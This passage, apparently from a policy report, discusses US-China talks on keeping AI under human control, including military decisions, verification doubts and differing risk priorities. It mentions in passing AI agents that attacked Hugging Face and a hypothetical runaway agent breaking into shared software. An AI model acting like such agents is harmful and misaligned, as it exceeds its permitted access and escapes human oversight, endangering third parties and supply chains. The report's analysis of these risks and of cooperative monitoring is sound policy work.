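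Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports American and Chinese accounts of the meeting. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

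Rediff's report mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no opening date for the incident channel. So the deadline produced a conversation between the leaders and a statement of principle, but it is unclear whether the experts began the technical work. Compliance with the military principle is also hard to check. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep similar assurances about nuclear weapons, because a weaker state that was losing ground might want to automate its response. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The principle also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had put those agents in charge of a military decision.

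### Cooperating without trust

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talking could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

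China and America may not be worried about the same risks. In an essay in September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for guardrails and named five risks of AI: hostile propaganda, attacks on infrastructure, data leaks, espionage and a "development gap", in which a few big players could cut others off from the AI supply chain and create a monopoly of closed models. Many Americans hope for roughly that last outcome. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at Trivium, says Chen's essay also dealt with existential risk. In her view, China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

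Zhang and Du answer that the United States can benefit from cooperating on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. If an AI agent breaks into shared software, the damage can spread through third countries and supply chains to both rivals, so each has a selfish reason to help contain it.

This answer works best for measures that are still worth taking if the other side cheats. Americans who publish a better way to monitor AI agents gain if Chinese developers use it and lose little if they don't. A country that warns its rival about a runaway agent also benefits, because the warning makes retaliation less likely. But a country that keeps to an agreed limit while its rival secretly breaks it could lose its lead. Such limits therefore need inspections, and the sceptics have good reason to doubt that either government would accept inspections soon.

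The measures that require the least trust, such as exchanging testing methods and answering each other's calls, also slow development least, so two countries that adopt them may still be racing. Better safety methods could even lead to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, by making a dangerous system seem worth trying.
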